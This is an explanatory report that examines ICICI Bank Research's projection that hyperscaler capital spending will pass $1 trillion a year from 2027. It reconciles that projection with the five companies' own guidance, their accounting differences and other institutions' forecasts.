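# The ICICI Bank Research projection that hyperscaler capital spending will exceed $1 trillion a year from 2027

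## What does the ICICI Bank Research report project?

In October 2026 ICICI Bank Research, the research team of one of India's largest private banks, projected that capital spending by five American technology companies would total $729 billion in 2026 and $1.069 trillion in 2027, then stay above $1 trillion a year through 2030. The five are Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), Microsoft and Oracle. Most of the money goes into data centres, which are large buildings full of servers, and the power and cooling equipment that keeps the servers running.

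All five companies had data centres long before the present boom, but AI increased the scale. BNN Bloomberg (2025) traces the surge in spending to the launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. A cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek, and worries about American tariffs did not hold the surge back for long. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the asset manager Vanguard, shows spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025.

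### The companies and what they build for

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres around the world. There is no official list of hyperscalers. BNN Bloomberg gives Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet as examples, many analysts add Meta, and IEEE ComSoc (2025), the communications society of the engineers' association IEEE, lists the same five companies as ICICI Bank Research. Totals for hyperscaler spending can therefore differ because they include different companies, even when forecasters agree on what each company will spend.

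Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out much of their capacity as cloud computing, which lets customers run software and store data on the companies' machines. The three companies' combined cloud revenue reached $126 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 38% from a year earlier, according to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026), and AI customers account for a fast-growing part of it. The companies also build capacity for their own products, including Alphabet's Google Search, YouTube and Gemini models, Microsoft's office software and Copilot assistants, and Amazon's online shop.

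Oracle, long a seller of databases and business software, now rents out computing capacity too, and OpenAI is among its largest customers. Meta is the exception, using its data centres to run its social networks, choose the posts and advertisements people see, and train its own AI models. Wright Research, an Indian investment firm, said in its review of early 2026 that investors worry more about Meta's spending than about the others' because Meta has no cloud revenue.

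AI infrastructure accounts for about three-quarters of the five companies' 2026 spending, according to an estimate IEEE ComSoc published at the end of 2025. Applied to the ICICI figure, that share would be roughly $550 billion. The rest covers ordinary computing and assets that have little to do with computing, such as Amazon's warehouses. But 85% of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue still comes from outside AI, according to Business Today's *The AI reality check* (2026).

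The five companies in the ICICI total also account for only part of the build-out. BCA Research, an investment research firm that IEEE ComSoc quotes, points to OpenAI's plans for $1.4 trillion of data centres, to the AI developers Anthropic and xAI, and to "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, younger companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Adding all of these to the ICICI total would count some spending twice, because OpenAI rents much of its capacity from the hyperscalers.

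### What kind of number this is

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years. For the hyperscalers, these are mostly servers, chips, buildings and power equipment. Capex excludes running costs such as a data centre's electricity and staff wages.

One starting point for estimating next year's capex is guidance, a company's public statement of what it expects to spend or earn. Executives usually give it with the quarterly results, often as a range, and they can change it three months later. Analysts at banks and brokerages then publish their own forecasts, and the average of those forecasts for a company is the consensus estimate. Adding up the consensus estimates for several companies gives a consensus for the group.

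The ICICI projection is one institution's forecast, but it is close to the consensus. Vanguard puts the consensus at about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and at least that much each year through 2030.

The report's three figures are based on different amounts of information from the companies. By October 2026, the companies had nine months of spending behind them and had given guidance for the rest of the year, so the 2026 figure is partly a total of money already spent. The 2027 figure concerns budgets that the companies were still setting. Forecasters have very little company information for 2028 to 2030, because the companies seldom give spending guidance that far ahead.

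### Where the projection comes from

"ICICI Bank Research" most likely means ICICI Bank's Economic Research team, which the bank describes as an in-house group that writes for its clients. The team publishes daily, weekly and monthly reports on growth, inflation, monetary and fiscal policy, global trade, and currency, commodity and bond markets, in India and abroad. It doesn't list individual American technology companies among its subjects, but spending on this scale affects several subjects it does list, because it adds to American growth and leads the companies to borrow in the bond market.

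Only the three figures can safely be attributed to the bank. Searches turn up neither the report nor any coverage of it in the Indian press, so its title, exact date, method and sources are unknown, as are any separate figures for 2028, 2029 and 2030. The projection deserves more weight if the team estimated each company's spending itself, because it would then be independent evidence. If the team added up estimates that other analysts had already published, the projection only restates the consensus. It is close to the consensus, which would fit the second case, but a forecaster working independently from the same guidance could easily reach a similar result.

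A reader looking for the report may well find the work of ICICI Securities instead, a separate brokerage firm in the same group. In June 2026 it published a report on land, cables and tax for data centres in India, which The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, covered. ICICI Securities counted a pipeline of 3.75 gigawatts in Mumbai and 1.36 gigawatts in Chennai (capacity is measured by the electrical power a data centre can draw), with more than 10.5 gigawatts across the country where developers are still acquiring land. It also described a tax holiday for eligible foreign cloud providers. None of this bears on what the five American companies will spend in total.

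About ten months before the bank's projection, ICICI Securities was less optimistic about the American boom. It expected the investment euphoria around AI to peak in 2026 and presented India, where older industries lead investment, as a hedge, according to Asianet Newsable's *India's old-economy capex a hedge against global AI boom* (2025). The bank projects that spending will rise by nearly half the year after that. The brokerage's view does not indicate what the bank thinks, but the two could both be right, because companies may keep paying for equipment they have already ordered after investors' euphoria fades.

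It is also unknown whether the bank drew any conclusion for India. Other Indian institutions do follow American capex closely, largely because they see it as competing for capital. SBI Funds, the State Bank of India's fund manager, argued in a report summarised in Prokerala's *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026) that the AI trade has drawn money out of most other assets, so a weaker AI trade should send some of it elsewhere, including to India. October's share prices fit this argument. The markets of South Korea and Taiwan, both closely tied to AI, fell by 16.2% and 5.7%, while India's Nifty index rose by about 1.9%. One month of prices is weak evidence, but it helps explain why an Indian bank's clients would want a forecast of what Microsoft and Amazon will spend.

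### What the figures add up to

The report projects that hyperscaler capital spending will rise from $729 billion in 2026 to $1.069 trillion in 2027, an increase of $340 billion, or about 47%. That increase is larger than the hyperscalers' total capital spending in 2024, by Vanguard's count. Growth would still slow in percentage terms, since ICICI's 2026 figure is about 75% above Vanguard's $416 billion for 2025, although the two sources may not cover exactly the same companies.

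After 2027 the projection gives a floor and no path. Very different futures would satisfy it, as some simple arithmetic shows (all amounts in trillions of dollars):

| Spending after 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the $1 trillion floor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.80 |
| Level with 2027 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 5.01 |
| Growing 47% a year | 1.57 | 2.30 | 3.37 | 9.04 |

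The top row shows the minimum spending that the projection implies, about $4.8 trillion over five years. In that case, spending drops by about 6% in 2028 and never recovers. The bottom row is not a forecast. It extends the 2027 growth rate, which also keeps spending above $1 trillion a year from 2027. The projection is therefore that spending will reach a very high level and not fall far from it. It does not imply continued growth, although a headline about "$1 trillion a year through 2030" can easily leave that impression.

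Vanguard's figures for the six years from 2020 to 2025 add up to about $1.2 trillion. Even at the projected minimum of $1 trillion a year, the five companies would nearly match that total in 2027 alone, spending almost $3 billion a day. From 2027 through 2030, they would spend $4 trillion.

### How large that is

In a report that The Tribune covered in May 2026, the investment bank Jefferies expected AI-related capex by the large American technology companies to reach about $700 billion that year. Jefferies put this at about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) and about 20% of US non-residential fixed investment, which is what businesses put into buildings, equipment and software. It was also equal to nearly 30% of the pre-tax profits of all American companies outside finance. The ICICI figure for 2027 would be roughly 3% of GDP if the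 economy stayed the same size. These ratios show only scale, because the companies also build abroad and not all of the money is investment in the United States.

Jayant Sinha, a former junior finance minister, compared the capital spending of India's companies with that of a single hyperscaler. Business Today's headline, *India Inc’s $150 billion capex dwarfed by Microsoft sized AI spend* (2026), summarizes the comparison. The ICICI figure for 2027 is about seven times that $150 billion. Split evenly, it would be about $214 billion for each of the five companies, more than all of corporate India invests, although the real split is far from even.

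Comparing the five-year total with a country's GDP makes the spending look several times larger relative to the economy than it is, because GDP is one year's output and the total builds up over several years. Business Today's *Big Tech's AI bill could reach $5.3 Trillion by 2030* (2026) takes its headline figure from a forecast by the investment bank Goldman Sachs and calls that sum higher than the GDP of Japan and India. The ICICI floor of $4.8 trillion is similar in size. It is fairer to compare yearly spending with yearly output.

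Even on that test, two financial firms disagree about whether the boom is historically large. In *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*, the Swiss bank UBS projected $1.3 trillion of AI capex in 2030 and called it modest. It would be about 1% of world GDP, against 1.5% to 4.5% for earlier waves of investment in railways, roads and factories for cars, computers, and telecommunications. SBI Funds, in the report that Prokerala summarises, expected AI capex to average 3.6% of US GDP between 2025 and 2032, compared with 1.1% in the dotcom cycle of 2000 and 2.2% in the railway boom of the nineteenth century.

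UBS's estimate of AI spending, 1% of world output, is nearly the same amount of money as SBI Funds' estimate of 3.6% of American output, because the American economy is about a quarter of the world's. Both amounts are in the range that ICICI Bank Research projects. The firms differ more on past booms, which UBS measures against world output and SBI Funds against American output, and their figures for the railways are hard to reconcile. Both firms also had a commercial interest, since UBS was recommending AI shares and SBI Funds manages Indian ones. American output seems the more natural comparison for spending by five American companies, though it overstates the burden to the extent that they build and raise money abroad.

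## Does $729 billion match what the five companies plan to spend in 2026?

The companies' plans come to more than $729 billion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion during the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Even without Oracle, those figures add up to as much as $740 billion, which is $11 billion more than ICICI projected for all five companies.

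Vanguard puts 2026 spending at $777 billion, which fits the companies' guidance better. If its chart covers the same five companies, that total leaves about $37 billion for Oracle. ICICI's $1.069 trillion for 2027 would be a 47% rise from $729 billion, but only a 38% rise from $777 billion.

### What each company plans to spend

Three of the five companies have fiscal years that match the calendar year, but Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May. The companies also count different things as capital expenditure, so the figures below are not strictly comparable.

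| Company | 2025 capital expenditure | Latest 2026 guidance | What the figure includes | Fiscal year ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $91.5 billion | $195–205 billion (October 28) | Purchases of property and equipment | December |
| Amazon | About $125 billion (guidance) | About $220 billion (October) | Data centres, and also warehouses | December |
| Microsoft | Part of the other $200 billion | About $170 billion (October 28) | Purchases and new finance leases, but no operating leases | June |
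| Meta | Part of the other $200 billion | Up to $145 billion (October) | Purchases and repayments of principal on finance leases | December |
| Oracle | Part of the other $200 billion | Guidance follows the fiscal year | Mostly data centres for its cloud business | May |

Alphabet's 2025 figure is calculated from the company's quarterly spending and growth rates, as reported from its results in Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Amazon's figure is the company's late-2025 guidance, as reported in Meticulous Research's *The AI Infrastructure Imperative*, and the final total may differ. Subtracting both from Vanguard's $416 billion for 2025 leaves about $200 billion for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together, again assuming that Vanguard counts the same five companies.

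Alphabet therefore plans to spend more than twice as much as in 2025. Amazon's plan for 2026 is about 76% above its 2025 guidance.

Microsoft and Alphabet both reported on October 28, about a week after Meta and a day before Amazon was due to report, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). A forecaster who published in the first three weeks of October would have worked from older guidance for all four.

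### How the guidance moved

According to Meticulous Research, Amazon raised its 2025 capital spending guidance to $125 billion, 61% more than it spent in 2024, and Alphabet raised its own several times, ending at $91–93 billion. Alphabet had spent $52.5 billion in 2024, and its actual 2025 spending fell within the final range.

Microsoft, by contrast, has lowered its 2026 guidance twice since the spring, from $190 billion after the first-quarter results to about $175 billion in July and about $170 billion in October.

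The July reduction came from an accounting change: Microsoft was going to classify more of its data-centre leases in a way that keeps them out of capital expenditure. Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, told analysts on the July call that its investment plans for calendar 2026 had not changed (Microsoft, 2026).

The October reduction seems to reflect late deliveries. In July, Hood expected Microsoft to spend more than $50 billion between July and September. It spent $45.2 billion, and Hood partly blamed late delivery of capacity by other companies, Herrera reported. The shortfall was about $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its guidance for the year by about the same amount, which suggests that it doesn't expect to catch up by December. Hood also said that demand still exceeded supply, so there is little sign that Microsoft wanted to build less.

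Wall Street analysts had also expected more. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives their forecast for the quarter as $50.67 billion. That was about 12% too high, even though they had three months of guidance to work with and were forecasting only one quarter for one company.

Alphabet, by contrast, must speed up its spending to reach its own target. By Rijo's count, it spent $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third, or about $132 billion in nine months. The third-quarter figure was the highest of the five quarters Rijo lists. To land within its guidance, Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion between October and December. That would be 23% to 42% more than in the third quarter, compared with a 14% rise from the second quarter to the third.

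If Alphabet's spending instead grew by the same amount as last time, about $6.4 billion, the fourth quarter would come to roughly $58 billion and the year to about $190 billion, which is $5 billion to $15 billion below its guidance. Alphabet knows its own delivery schedule, so the guidance is probably the better estimate. But a few late deliveries can push billions of dollars of spending from one quarter into the next, as happened at Microsoft in the autumn, and at the end of December that also moves the spending into the next year.

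Companies can also change these plans on purpose, and fairly quickly. When an analyst asked Hood in July how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry turned out to have built too much, she answered that most of the money now goes on processors, which have relatively short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases. Land and buildings are a smaller part of the cost, and Microsoft can delay much of that work too. Guidance for the last quarter of a year is fairly firm because much of the equipment is already on order, but companies have a good deal of room to change their plans for later years.

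### How much of it is for AI

The companies' totals include non-AI spending such as Amazon's warehouses. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the money, according to an estimate from outside the companies.

Microsoft does disclose a split, but by how long the assets last rather than what they are for. Short-lived assets are mainly CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any server, and GPUs, which do most of the computing for AI models. Long-lived assets are mainly land and buildings. Short-lived assets made up roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion in capital spending between April and June, or about $27 billion. In the next quarter they accounted for about three-quarters of $45.2 billion, or $34 billion. A year earlier the share was half, according to 财联社.

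The $34 billion includes some non-AI spending and omits some of Microsoft's AI spending for the quarter. It covers CPUs, which also run ordinary websites and databases, and Hood said in July that customers were increasingly building products that use AI and non-AI equipment together. Some of the new buildings exist mainly to house AI chips, but their cost is in the other category.

Part of the increase also comes from higher prices. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October results, lists higher memory and storage costs as part of the spending on short-lived assets. In July, Hood had also mentioned more expensive components. The rise in capital expenditure therefore overstates the rise in computing capacity, but Microsoft has not published by how much.

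Some AI hardware is not counted as capital expenditure. Alphabet designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has begun selling complete TPU systems to customers. Accountants record goods held for sale as inventory, separately from equipment a company keeps for its own use. Rijo found that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Alphabet has not explained the increase, but the TPU business seems the obvious cause. The roughly $11 billion of cash that went into inventory does not count towards the $195–205 billion.

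### How finance leases change Microsoft's total

Hyperscalers rent some of their data centres, often for many years from the developer that built them. Accountants classify these rentals as finance leases or operating leases. A finance lease is so much like a purchase that the company records it as though it had borrowed the money and bought the building. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent.

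Suppose Microsoft takes a 15-year lease on a new data centre, with payments that have a present value of $5 billion. If it is a finance lease, Microsoft adds $5 billion to its capital expenditure in the quarter when the lease begins, even though it will pay the cash over 15 years. If it is an operating lease, Microsoft adds nothing, although the building, servers and monthly payments could be identical.

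American accounting rules use several tests to distinguish finance leases from operating leases. One is whether the lease covers most of the asset's useful life, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. Until the middle of 2026 Microsoft assumed that its data centres would last 15 years, so the lease in the example covered 100% of the building's life and was a finance lease. Since July 2026 it has assumed 25 years, so the same lease now covers 60% and becomes an operating lease unless it meets one of the other tests.

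This change lowered Microsoft's 2026 capital expenditure guidance from $190 billion in the spring to about $175 billion in July, without reducing the number of servers. It applied only to leases beginning in the second half of the year, so the effect on a full year could be larger.

Even the leases that remain in the total make a difference, as two recent quarters show (in billions of dollars):

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Of which finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment |
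|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2026 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 35.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 45.2 | 7.4 | 39.4 |
| Both quarters | 86.2 | 13.0 | 75.2 |

The first row comes from Microsoft's July call and the second from AlphaSense. The last two columns don't add up exactly to total capital expenditure because Microsoft often receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another. Over the six months, the cash measure is $11 billion, or about 13%, lower. If the same ratio held for all of 2026, Microsoft's $170 billion would be about $148 billion on the cash measure.

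Cash paid for property and equipment is also the closest match to Alphabet's published figure, so adding Microsoft's $170 billion to Alphabet's $205 billion mixes two measures. Meta uses a third measure, which counts repayments on finance leases as they fall due rather than the leases' full value at the start.

Leases can distort growth rates as well. In the third quarter of 2025 Microsoft's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, of which $11.1 billion was tied to new data-centre leases, according to Converge Digest. A year later the total was 30% higher, but leases had fallen to $7.4 billion. Leaving leases out of both quarters, spending rose from $23.8 billion to $37.8 billion, or by 59%. Microsoft was leasing less and buying far more, which the headline figure hides. (Leases are also a way of raising money, but that is a separate matter from how to count them.)

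### Converting Microsoft's spending to the calendar year

Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026. Only half of it fell in calendar 2026, and because spending was rising quickly, it was the cheaper half of the two calendar years that got left in. To convert, one drops the quarters from July to December 2025 and adds those from July to December 2026 (amounts in billions of dollars):

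| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Fiscal year | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 34.9 | 2026 | 2025 |
| October–December 2025 | About 38 (estimate) | 2026 | 2025 |
| January–March 2026 | About 34 (implied) | 2026 | 2026 |
| April–June 2026 | 41.0 | 2026 | 2026 |
| July–September 2026 | 45.2 | 2027 | 2026 |
| October–December 2026 | Just over 50 (guidance) | 2027 | 2026 |

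Two of these numbers are approximate. The figure for January to March is the $170 billion guidance minus spending in the other three quarters of 2026. The figure for October to December 2025 is based on the assumption that spending in the same quarter of 2026 will be 30% higher, as it was in the quarter before.

On these numbers, Microsoft spent about $148 billion in fiscal 2026 and will spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026. The difference of roughly $22 billion arises only because the two years start in different months. It would be somewhat larger if Microsoft had not reclassified its leases in July, because that change lowers the figures for the two newest quarters.

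The same problem is worse for Oracle, whose fiscal 2026 ran from June 2025 to May 2026, so seven of its twelve months fall in 2025. Anyone compiling a total for "2026" must either convert these two companies' figures to the calendar year or add up everything labelled 2026. The second method is easier, but it gives a lower total while spending is growing.

### Why ICICI's figure is lower

The ranges in the companies' guidance explain little of the gap. Using the bottom of Alphabet's range lowers the four-company total from $740 billion to $730 billion, which is still above $729 billion before counting Oracle. For $729 billion to also include the $37 billion for Oracle that Vanguard's total implies, Meta would have to spend about $107 billion, far below the $145 billion at the top of its plans.

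Old guidance is a more natural explanation, because the new figures came out late in October. But Microsoft's previous guidance was $175 billion, higher than its current guidance, so using it would make the gap harder to explain. An out-of-date estimate could explain the gap only if it was well below the present plans of Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. It would also have been low for its time, because analysts at Bank of America and Evercore were already forecasting more than $800 billion for 2026 in the spring.

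ICICI Bank Research may also have expected the companies to spend less than they planned. Spending of $190 billion would fit Alphabet's recent pace, and Microsoft had already spent less than it had forecast for one quarter. But this lowers the total by only about $15 billion, which again leaves very little of the $729 billion for Oracle.

The two measurement problems have larger effects. Using Microsoft's cash spending instead of its reported capital expenditure removes about $22 billion, and using its fiscal year instead of the calendar year removes about the same amount. Either change alone lowers the total for the four companies to $718 billion. That leaves $11 billion of the $729 billion for Oracle, which is too little given the scale of its data centre construction.

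Together they come much closer. Finance leases made up $11.1 billion of Microsoft's spending in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and $5.6 billion in the fourth. If the two quarters in between fell in that range, Microsoft's fiscal 2026 spending without leases was about $110–120 billion. Adding the top figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta gives $680–690 billion, which leaves $40–50 billion of the ICICI total for Oracle. That amount is believable and not far from what Vanguard's total implies.

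A forecaster could also reach this combination without doing anything unusual. Financial databases commonly take capital expenditure from the cash flow statement, which leaves out new finance leases, and they file each company's results under its own fiscal year. An analyst who added up the five companies' 2026 figures from such a database would get a total of this kind.

Measurement differences are large enough to account for the gap, while the other explanations mostly are not. ICICI Bank Research may not have counted this way, though, because several smaller differences could add up to the same $729 billion. Telling these possibilities apart would require the bank's figures for each company. On the usual calendar-year basis, with Microsoft's finance leases included, the companies' guidance points to a total closer to Vanguard's $777 billion.

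## How does $1 trillion a year from 2027 compare with other forecasts?

Most other forecasters also expect the hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, and several expect a good deal more than ICICI's $1.069 trillion. Some totals include Chinese companies, some leave out Oracle, and some cover every data centre in the world.

### What the forecasters published

One of the higher forecasts is S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), which covers ICICI's five companies and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. The $1.3 trillion must refer to spending in 2027 alone, because spending in 2026 and 2027 together would be far higher.

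TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, follows nine companies: the same five and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It has repeatedly raised its forecast of their combined capital spending in 2026. In May the forecast was about $830 billion, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). By early August it was $886.7 billion, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), which carries TrendForce's research. In October TrendForce forecast $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

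The investment banks' figures are available only second-hand. The Indian news agency ANI reported Jefferies's forecast in *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026). Two reports of Bank of America's forecast differ on the 2026 figure. The news site Parameter wrote in the spring that Bank of America and the investment bank Evercore both expected more than $1 trillion in 2027, with forecasts for 2026 between $800 billion and $900 billion. In *BofA*, posted on an investor forum at the end of July, an account called Equity research (2026) gave the bank's 2026 figure as $730 billion.

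Three other forecasts cover more than the five companies' spending. Robeco's *Hyper-scalers accelerate* (2026), a newsletter from the Dutch asset manager, gives a total for cloud and data operators worldwide. The market research firm Dell'Oro counts all data-centre spending, whoever owns the building. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports the firm's outlook for 2026, and Business Journal Daily reports its forecast for 2030. The research firm Gartner estimates what AI providers spend on infrastructure, according to Dhruvaraj's *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (2026).

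| Forecaster | Date | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICICI Bank Research | October 2026 | Capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $729 billion | $1.069 trillion | Above $1 trillion a year through 2030 |
| Vanguard (consensus) | Undated | Capex of hyperscalers, not named | $777 billion | About $1.1 trillion | About $1.2, $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in 2028, 2029 and 2030 |
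| Bank of America and Evercore | Spring 2026 | Capex of hyperscalers | $800–900 billion | Above $1 trillion | None reported |
| Bank of America | July 2026 | Capex of the same five as ICICI | $730 billion | Above $1 trillion | Above $1 trillion in 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | June 2026 | AI spending by large technology companies | None reported | None reported | $5.3 trillion in total by 2030 |
| Jefferies | July 2026 | Capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $695 billion | $870 billion | None reported |
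| S&P Global Ratings | August 2026 | Capex of the five and SpaceX | None reported | Above $1.3 trillion | Slower growth from 2028 |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Capex of the five and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Above $1.5 trillion | None reported |
| Robeco | Spring 2026 | Capital investment of cloud and data operators worldwide | $840 billion | Above $1 trillion | None reported |
| Dell'Oro | Early 2026 and June 2026 | All data-centre capex worldwide | Above $1 trillion | None reported | $1.7 trillion in 2030 |
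| Gartner | October 2026 | AI providers' infrastructure | Nearly $1 trillion | Part of the later total | $6 trillion over 2027–2030 |

The forecasts' dates matter almost as much as their definitions, because a July forecast may look cautious beside an October one simply because it is older. TrendForce's 2026 forecast rose by $127 billion between May and October, partly because memory chips became much more expensive. Its 2027 forecast rose from about $1.3 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion in about ten weeks. At the end of August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that spending would grow by 50% in 2027, and by mid-October the firm had raised that to 60%.

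### The same five companies

TrendForce's total includes Chinese firms. In August, DRAMeXchange put the five American companies at nearly 90% of the nine-company total. If that share still held in October, the five would spend about $860 billion in 2026 and about $1.38 trillion in 2027.

The first of those numbers looks too high. The companies' own guidance, with an allowance for Oracle, comes to roughly $780–790 billion at most. Different definitions probably don't explain the gap, because TrendForce's and Vanguard's figures for 2025 nearly match. TrendForce's growth rate of 106% implies that the nine companies spent about $465 billion that year, and 90% of that is $418 billion, close to Vanguard's $416 billion. The estimates differ only for 2026, when TrendForce seems to expect more spending than the companies do. TrendForce may also be counting some advance payments to suppliers, which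 EconoTimes lists among the reasons for its higher outlook.

S&P's summary gives no separate figure for SpaceX. If the other five companies spent only the $1.069 trillion that ICICI projects, SpaceX would have to spend at least $231 billion in 2027 to reach S&P's total, which is hard to believe because it is more than Amazon plans to spend in 2026. If SpaceX instead spends $50–100 billion, which is only an assumption, S&P's forecast for the other five is at least $1.2 trillion.

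The Jefferies forecast excludes Oracle, which will probably spend between $37 billion and $50 billion in 2026, judging by the Vanguard and ICICI totals. Adding that to the Jefferies figure gives a five-company total of $732–745 billion for 2026. If Oracle's spending then grows by between 25% and 100% in 2027, the total for that year would be $916–970 billion. Oracle would need to spend $130 billion in 2027 to bring the total to $1 trillion.

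The next table shows the adjusted figures in billions of dollars. The last column also removes differences between the forecasts for 2026 by applying each forecaster's 2027 growth rate to Vanguard's 2026 figure of $777 billion.

| Forecast | Adjustment | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 if 2026 is $777 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October | Minus 10% for the Chinese companies | About 860 | About 1,380 | About 1,240 |
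| S&P Global Ratings | Minus an assumed 50–100 for SpaceX | – | At least 1,200 | – |
| Vanguard | None | 777 | About 1,100 | About 1,100 |
| ICICI Bank Research | None | 729 | 1,069 | About 1,140 |
| Bank of America, July | None | 730 | Above 1,000 | – |
| Jefferies | Plus Oracle | 732–745 | 916–970 | About 970 |

ICICI's figure for 2027 is therefore near the consensus, above Jefferies and well below S&P and TrendForce. It is low because the bank starts from a smaller 2026 total, even though it projects stronger growth than the consensus does. If that total is smaller because it omits Microsoft's finance leases and uses fiscal years, the 2027 figure presumably does the same, and the like-for-like number would be closer to $1.14 trillion.

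Jefferies is the only forecaster here whose figures imply that the five companies will spend less than $1 trillion in 2027. Its forecast dates from July 24, before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported their second-quarter results, so the bank may well have raised it since. In the same report, Jefferies argued that investors had begun to question the returns on AI spending, and it expected them to do so more.

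### Spending by companies and spending on AI

Gartner's and Dell'Oro's totals include many other companies' spending, and Gartner's covers only AI, so neither can confirm or contradict the ICICI projection directly.

Gartner's figures can still serve as a rough check. Suppose three-quarters of the five companies' capex goes into AI, as IEEE ComSoc estimated for 2026. On Vanguard's numbers, they would then spend about $580 billion on AI in 2026, or 58% of Gartner's total of nearly $1 trillion. The consensus for 2027 through 2030 totals $4.6 trillion of capex. About $3.5 trillion of that would be for AI, or 57% of Gartner's $6 trillion. The two sets of figures are consistent if the five companies' share of the market stays roughly constant.

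If the five companies spend only ICICI's minimum of $1 trillion a year, their share of AI spending would fall to about half, leaving other companies and governments to spend the remaining $3 trillion. This is possible because the smaller AI cloud companies are expanding quickly, but they would have to keep raising money on that scale. The five companies might also devote more than three-quarters of their budgets to AI by then, which would raise their share.

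Dell'Oro's forecast suggests a similar level of spending in 2030. The firm put data-centre spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $600 billion, according to Business Journal Daily. That is about 60% of the worldwide figure Dell'Oro later gave for 2026. If the four companies kept that share of the $1.7 trillion that Dell'Oro expects in 2030, they would spend about $1 trillion on data centres that year. This total excludes Oracle's spending and Amazon's spending on warehouses.

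Goldman's $5.3 trillion is harder to compare because the result depends on its starting year. If it covers 2026 to 2030, it is within about 2% of the consensus total of $5.4 trillion for those years. If it starts in 2025, about $4.9 trillion is left for 2026 to 2030, which is closer to ICICI's minimum of $4.8 trillion. Business Today also describes Goldman's figure as AI spending, whereas the other two totals cover all capex.

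### Whether ICICI's figures are independent

Bank of America's July total covers the same five companies as ICICI's and differs from it by only $1 billion. Both banks expect spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027. The two forecasts may not be independent, because separate estimates of Amazon's budget, Oracle's expansion and Microsoft's leases would be unlikely to produce totals this close, although Bank of America's figure may be rounded.

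Bank of America and Vanguard seem to measure capex differently, which helps explain why the bank's $729 billion for 2026 is below the companies' guidance. According to Equity research, the bank expected growth of about 100% in 2026, which implies that the five companies spent about $365 billion in 2025. That is roughly $50 billion below Vanguard's figure for that year, and the gap in 2026 is $47 billion. Because 2025 is already over, the similar gap suggests a difference in measurement rather than a lower forecast for 2026. The bank's growth rate for Alphabet, about 118%, supports this too, because it implies spending of about $200 billion, the middle of Alphabet's own guidance range.

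The bank's higher forecast from the spring probably used a different definition or covered more companies. A real cut to the forecast between May and July would be strange, since Alphabet was raising its guidance during those months.

ICICI Bank Research may therefore have taken its figures from Bank of America, or both may have used the same database of analysts' estimates. The database seems more likely, because the forum post gives no figures beyond 2028, while ICICI's projection and the consensus both stay above $1 trillion through 2030. The shared source is only inferred from matching numbers, and no available material from either bank confirms it. If the inference is right, ICICI's projection, Bank of America's July total and Vanguard's chart count as a single piece of evidence. TrendForce, S&P and Jefferies would then be more useful comparisons, and their figures for 2027 are much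 further apart.

### What the companies have said about 2027

Searches turn up no dollar figure for calendar 2027 from any of the five companies. Companies usually give guidance for a new year with their fourth-quarter results, in late January or February, so forecasters writing in October had to work from less direct evidence.

The best of that evidence is how much the companies plan to spend in the fourth quarter of 2026. If Alphabet and Microsoft kept spending at the fourth-quarter rate their guidance implies, Alphabet would spend $252–292 billion in 2027 and Microsoft about $200 billion. Their combined spending would be 24% to 31% higher than in 2026. If Alphabet spends only $58 billion in the fourth quarter, as its recent growth suggests, the combined increase would still be 20%.

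If Amazon, Meta and Oracle are increasing their spending as quickly as the other two companies, which they may not be, the five would spend between about $930 billion and $1.02 trillion in 2027 just by holding the rate they reach at the end of 2026. ICICI's $1.069 trillion would require only 5% to 15% more than that. Much of the projected 47% rise would therefore have happened by the end of 2026.

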